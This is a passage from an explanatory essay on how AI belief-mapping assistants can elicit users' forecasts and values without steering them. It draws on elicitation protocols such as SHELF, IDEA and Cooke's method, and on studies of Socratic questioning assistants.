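Whoever reads the records shouldn't know the conclusion in advance. When the AI auditor in Su's experiment knew what people had answered, it found relevant evidence for 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions but only 15 per cent of the wrong ones. In a second audit, where it saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas, predictions were right about as often when it found relevant evidence (43 per cent) as when it didn't (41 per cent). Knowing the answers had apparently affected what evidence the auditor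 found. An investigator who knows that a map ends at 0.79 could likewise find reasons why it should end there.

A model's own account of its sources isn't enough either. GPT-5 quoted passages from the interviews to support its predictions, but the quotations didn't show that those passages had determined the predictions. Removing a passage and running the prediction again is a better test.

Even perfect records have gaps, because they contain no entry for a question that nobody asked.

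### A bias that every version shares

A comparison between versions measures only the difference between them. If one question order raises forecasts by 8 points and the other by 3, the test shows a difference of 5 points, but if both raise them by 8, it shows none. In the experiment on unemployment, both versions mention a threshold of 15 per cent, so the test can't detect any influence from that figure. The developer can vary the threshold in another experiment, but she first has to suspect that it influences forecasts.

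For factual beliefs, the assistant could get around this by asking questions with known answers, such as past unemployment in countries that users know little about, using the same kinds of categories and thresholds. If users' estimates are too high under every version, the cause is something other than the difference between versions, though it may be the users' own pessimism. The project behind Prava's model used known answers to correct a different bias, experts' tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. It adjusted their ranges on questions with known outcomes, then confirmed that the correction also worked on other data.

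Because nobody can look up the right answer to a question of value, Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as an outside standard for policy questions. In these polls, a random sample of citizens votes, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then votes again. Proposals that had gained more support in earlier polls also tended to gain more in the conversations with AI, while the chats about travel showed no such pattern.

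This is somewhat reassuring about the direction in which the models moved people. But, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, AI may have changed opinions in a different way than the polls did. An assistant could bring its users to the same average answer as a well-informed group of citizens by giving them a slider that started at that answer.

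## How to limit steering

A developer who finds that a feature steers users still needs a better replacement. Statisticians and risk analysts have worked for decades on how to elicit beliefs without distorting them, because governments often need experts' probabilities where data are scarce. They follow protocols, which are fixed sequences of steps designed to guard against known biases. Three of the best known are SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), IDEA (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and Cooke's method.

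### SHELF

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes a SHELF workshop he ran in 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

SHELF starts with an evidence dossier. The client drafts a summary of the relevant research, the experts add anything missing, and everyone reviews it just before the questions begin. The dossier is there because people give too much weight to evidence that comes to mind easily, such as recent findings or their own work. The experts also agree on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate and practise on another question.

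Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest values they find plausible. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside those limits. If they could believe that, they should widen the limits. Starting with the extremes is meant to counter overconfidence.

The experts give a median only after they have set their lower and upper limits. The median is the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. They then split each half the same way to get the quartiles. The facilitator suggests no numbers, so the only anchors are the experts' own limits, which pull their estimates in opposite directions.

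After the experts discuss their differences, the facilitator fits a curve to the group's answers and explains what it implies. In 2014 the experts rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical and their expectations weren't. The next curve ruled out any fall of more than 2 per cent, and they accepted this as close enough.

Most of this works with one person. An assistant could ask the woman with the unemployment forecast for the lowest and highest rates she finds plausible in ten years, then for her median and quartiles. If her upper quartile is 13 per cent, she gives a probability of 0.25 to rates above 13 per cent, so her probability for rates above 15 per cent must be somewhat lower. The assistant can show her that figure and ask whether it seems right.

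The dossier is harder to transfer to an AI assistant, because an assistant that compiles it also chooses the facts. The user should at least be able to add her own facts and see where the others came from.

The group's final answer shouldn't go on a belief map. In SHELF, the experts judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all, and O'Hagan says the result represents that imaginary observer's beliefs. If the woman and the assistant negotiated a figure this way, it might be a good forecast, but it wouldn't be her credence.

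The protocol's reputation rests more on experience than on experiments. Studies that compared asking for limits before and after a best guess found at most a small benefit from asking for the limits first. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which leading protocol is most accurate, because a proper test would need many real experts, assigned at random, answering questions in their own fields.

### IDEA and Cooke's method

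In the IDEA protocol, experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator's help, and then make a second round of private estimates, which the analyst combines with a formula. The private first round keeps junior experts from following senior ones. The second round is also private so that nobody has to give in for the sake of agreement. Pressure to agree can leave a group overconfident.

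An assistant can take the place of the other experts. The woman gives her forecast, hears the assistant's evidence and arguments, and then gives a second forecast without any comment from it. Her map should keep both forecasts so she can later see how much the conversation changed her answer. The final step, averaging the forecasts, doesn't work here because the result would be partly the assistant's opinion.

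Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that experts usually give three values for each question: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 95 per cent chance of falling below. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall between the low and high values, with about one below and one above. An expert with six answers outside the range is probably overconfident. The method also scores how informative the ranges are, because anyone can include the true answer by giving a huge range.

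According to O'Hagan, these weights beat equal weights in analyses of past applications. But those analyses tested the weights on other seed questions, not on the quantities the experts were there to estimate.

This check can't work for statements of value, because no analyst has a correct answer for how much freedom matters compared with safety. It is also weak for distant forecasts. Hanea and Nane say the best seed questions come from the same subject and have answers that become known soon after the interview. For a forecast about unemployment in 2030, that might mean asking about next month's rate. But someone can predict next month's rate well by knowing this month's, so a good answer is little evidence that they can predict what AI will do to office work in ten years. Hanea and Nane add that it isn't yet known how well experts carry their knowledge over to neighbouring subjects.

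Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. So a user's good record on credences in single claims is no reason to trust the conditional probabilities she gives for links on the map.

With only one user, there is nobody to weight her against. Seed questions might be more useful for testing the assistant, since she has to decide how much to trust its forecasts. Their answers would need to be published after the model was trained, or it might just repeat them from its training data.

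### A building code for preferences

Payne and colleagues meant their "building code" to reduce faults in how people construct preferences. They say its guidelines must suit the interview's purpose, which may be prediction or design. An interviewer who wants to predict what a shopper will buy should probably question her under ordinary conditions, even if that means she is rushed or poorly informed. To help her design values she can live by, the interviewer should give her information, time and practice.

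A belief map can record what the woman thinks today or, if she wants, help her reach a better-considered worldview. An interview for the first purpose should interfere with her views as little as possible. For the second, the assistant should challenge her, but then the map no longer shows what she thought when she arrived. Saving one map before the challenges and another afterwards would avoid confusing the two.

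*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to use the building code with two managers of oyster habitats. Decision makers first apply values the analyst gives them to tasks unrelated to their own decision, so that they learn the method before examining their own priorities. They then practise on a familiar decision before turning to the real one.

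The test looked for the prominence effect, people's tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust the options to be equally good. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. With only two people, the test shows that the procedure can be carried out, but it is weak evidence that the procedure removed a bias. Still, an assistant could easily copy the training by letting the woman map an invented person's views first and make her beginner's mistakes on that map.

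### Rules for the five steps

The table lists rules for a belief-mapping assistant based on these ideas. "Tested" means an experiment compared people's answers with and without the rule. "Borrowed" means people already use the rule in another setting. "Only reasoned" means only an argument supports the rule.

| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Record the user's answer before showing any suggestion | Borrowed from SHELF and IDEA |
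| Asking | Give no starting figure, or one at each end | Tested on preferences about apartments |
| Asking | Vary the order, and repeat important questions in another form | Borrowed from surveys and SHELF |
| Extracting statements | Let the user name the statements | Borrowed from hand-drawn maps |
| Linking | Let the user draw the links | Borrowed from hand-drawn maps |
| Read-back summary | Keep the user's own words beside each paraphrase | Only reasoned |
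| Proposing repairs | Show several repairs with their consequences, including no repair | Only reasoned |
| All steps | Make every change reversible | Only reasoned |

Even the tested rule comes from a different task, and the experiment was too small to show which remedy works better. Taking the user's answer first has some indirect support from research on people making decisions with AI. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) summarises that research: people accept wrong suggestions from AI and need deliberate friction to become critical again. Having to answer before seeing the AI's answer is one kind of friction.

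A user's first answer can anchor her later ones, so it helps to ask again in a different form. SHELF recommends changing the method between the individual and group rounds, because experts who have already given medians tend to bargain over them instead of thinking afresh. Similarly, the assistant could ask for a credence first and a median and quartiles later. It could also reverse the order of the questions. If her answers then disagree, it should show her both.

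Naming statements and drawing links is hard work, and some people will not know how to start with an empty canvas. The assistant could leave the canvas empty at first and offer several suggestions only when the user asks for help. Even then, the suggestions might leave out something the user believes. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* (Lara and del Valle, 2026) repeats a similar worry that when systems ask people about their tastes, preset categories may leave out some of their interests.

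Keeping the user's words on the map lets her compare them with the paraphrase and see, for example, that "my office" has become "office work" in general. She may still approve the change, since people often preferred an AI's version of their opinion to their own, and warnings didn't make them edit more.

A list of repairs can also steer users. If raising the unemployment forecast is always listed first or already ticked, some users will choose it for that reason. The assistant should vary the order, preselect nothing, and describe each repair in words as well as numbers, for example "AI does most office work, but most people still have jobs". Leaving the contradiction in place should take no more clicks than removing it.

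Being able to undo changes is worth having but does little by itself. The Swedish participants who accepted false survey answers had been free to change them. An undo button also has to reverse everything that followed from a change. If the woman takes back a repair but the program keeps the credences it recalculated from it, the repair still affects her map.

SHELF keeps a written record of each step for similar reasons, and O'Hagan points out a gap in his own. In the 2014 workshop, the experts as a group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4 per cent, although only one of them had individually given it less than 0.25. He questioned this and they explained their reasons, but the exchange isn't in the record, so a reader can't tell whether anyone checked. An assistant can log every question automatically, so it should do better than a human facilitator in this respect.

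### Asking instead of telling

Some philosophers would go further and build assistants that mainly ask questions, as Socrates did. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that as life becomes more complicated, people without AI's help may be overwhelmed by decisions and lose their agency, meaning their ability to act effectively. But if they do use AI, it may become a kind of "autocomplete for life" that frames every choice for them, and they may lose their autonomy.

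Koralus is especially worried about personalised nudges. When everyone sees the same warning label on a soft drink, people can argue about whether it should be there, but if an AI nudges each person differently, they have no shared experience to argue about. Belief mapping has the same problem, because two users of a slanted assistant could compare their interviews and find little in common. Koralus proposes AI that asks open-ended questions to help people inquire for themselves, without leading them to a conclusion somebody else has picked.

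Questions can lead people too. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes a definition of instructional dialogue in which a teacher "leads" a student to "certain answers or understandings", and notes that people often call this Socratic questioning. Times Higher Education's *When AI asks why and facilitates critical thinking* describes Socratic Mind, a classroom tool. Instructors gave it possible answers and common misconceptions in advance, and its follow-up questions "nudged" students towards better reasoning within the instructor's framework. That is reasonable in a course where the instructor knows the subject. A belief-mapping assistant has no set of correct answers for the woman's worldview, and if a designer gave it one, its questions would steer her towards those answers.

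Koralus replies in the preprint of *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that human reason aims, at least weakly, at "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a person's judgments would survive an appropriate range of further questions. On this view, if a question helps a person towards that state, she owns the result, whether she or an AI asked it.

Suppose a question about lost jobs raises the woman's forecast to 0.6, and one about new jobs then lowers it to 0.45. She wasn't in equilibrium at 0.6. If further questions from either side leave her near 0.45, she has better grounds for holding that forecast. This standard is useful because it implies that an assistant should follow one good question with another from a different direction. It doesn't specify what range of questions is appropriate, though, and an assistant that chooses badly could make a poor forecast look stable. Chip's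 one-sided questions to conspiracy theorists show how easily the range can be too narrow.

Lara and del Valle apply the Socratic method to recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Their assistant would ask users whether their desires fit together, whether they know the relevant facts, and whether they have considered alternatives, but it would never tell them what to want. Lara and del Valle admit that these standards aren't free of values, but they distinguish a commitment to how people should deliberate from one to what they should conclude.

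The distinction is harder to maintain on a belief map. Coherence is a standard for deliberation, but the woman's contradiction can be resolved in several ways, and the assistant's next question may determine which one she finds. Asking "What could stop office automation from causing unemployment?" invites her to weaken the link between the two, while asking "Did your unemployment forecast take AI into account?" invites her to raise the forecast. Both questions are fair, so the assistant should ask both before she decides.

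*Rage against the authority machines* describes another proposal, which openly calls such prompts "Socratic nudges" and would judge them by how productive they make the user's arguments. But prompts could score well on this measure even if the user produced ten good arguments for one side and none for the other.

### Evidence on Socratic assistants

The most direct comparison of questioning with other conversation styles had no human participants. In *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ekşi (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, play both 159 young adults and their conversation partners. Each simulated person rated the claim that individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change on a seven-point scale, had five exchanges with one type of partner, and rated it again.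 The "steelman" partner gave the strongest case against the person's position, the Socratic partner only probed their reasoning, and the neutral partner gave balanced information. Of the 159 results, 155 were usable.

| Partner | Average change in agreement | Rated autonomy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Steelman | −0.42 | 4.26 |
| Socratic | +1.06 | 4.20 |
| Neutral | +1.37 | 4.35 |

The Socratic and neutral results didn't differ significantly, and neither did the autonomy ratings. Ekşi suggests that the steelman partner may have provoked resistance, but the effect looks more like persuasion. The thesis implies that most of the simulated people initially agreed with the claim, and many of those who talked with the steelman partner said afterwards that systemic change mattered more.

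Opinions shifted by a whole point after conversations with the partner who offered no arguments, yet the simulated people in those conversations reported nearly as much autonomy as everyone else. But the study had no group without a conversation, so the shift may have come from how the model rates the same claim a second time. Ekşi presents the study as a pilot and warns against generalizing the results to humans. The study doesn't estimate how a Socratic assistant would affect real users, but it is a good argument for running the same comparison with people and measuring their opinions as well as their sense of autonomy.

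Studies with people have mostly measured effort and engagement. In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, users of a chatbot that ended its answers with hints at further questions put more effort into forming their opinions and considered more perspectives than users of simpler chatbots. *Scaling Socratic Dialogue with Generative AI* (Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students' reflections suggest AI questioning helped them engage, especially those who were already fully engaged.

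These results are encouraging for teaching, but a slanted series of questions could also make people think hard. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance* warns of a "mimicry trap", in which people mistake fluent, Socratic-sounding questions for teaching that improves reasoning. A designer could make a similar mistake by assuming that an assistant respects autonomy because it asks questions.

### What the safeguards cost

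Careful elicitation takes time. The experts in O'Hagan's workshop spent the morning on training and evidence, and did not begin the judgment he describes until a quarter past two. If a belief map has 200 statements and each gets five minutes of questioning, the interview will last nearly 17 hours. Half the nursing students in *An Exploratory Qualitative Study of Postgraduate Nursing Students' Experiences of Using GenAI* used AI for Socratic questioning and valued it, though two mentioned how long it took.

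The safeguards can also fail when users get tired. A user who has already compared repairs for thirty contradictions may accept the first repair offered for the next one. Lara and del Valle worry that too much friction will seem paternalistic or drive users away, and ask why a company would want a less fluid product.

When there are many quantities to estimate, O'Hagan recommends a method that food safety regulators use to save effort. They get a quick estimate and a likely range for each quantity, vary them one at a time to see how much the result changes, and question experts carefully only about those that matter. Suppose the woman gives rough ranges for three probabilities, with quick estimates of 0.9 for AI doing most office work (A), 0.8 for high unemployment if that happens (B given A), and 0.1 for high unemployment if it doesn't. Together, these estimates put the probability of high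 unemployment at 0.73.

| Number varied | Her rough range | Resulting probability of high unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| B given A | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| B given not A | 0 to 0.3 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

The assistant should spend most of its time on B given A, where her probability could end up above or below 50%, and hardly any on the last number. This shortcut can fail if a quick question is slanted, because the resulting range could be so narrow that the assistant never revisits it.

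A more serious problem arises if the assistant avoids influence by keeping quiet. Suppose the woman says unemployment in her country has passed 15 per cent twice in her lifetime, when it has never gone above 12. If the assistant only asks how this affects her forecast, it helps her reason from a mistake. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* accepts something similar in its plan for SocrAI, a Socratic assistant for moral questions. SocrAI might learn that the best way to make a user's concepts more precise is to leave inaccuracies unmentioned and follow the user's arguments to the end. According to the paper, this is not a problem because the aim is only a better argument. But a user who leaves before the end keeps the inaccuracy, and a belief map would store it.

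An assistant can correct a user's mistakes without steering her. It can record her first forecast, give the correction with its source, and then ask for her forecast again. It has to correct mistakes whether they raise or lower her forecast, or its choice of corrections will push the forecast one way.
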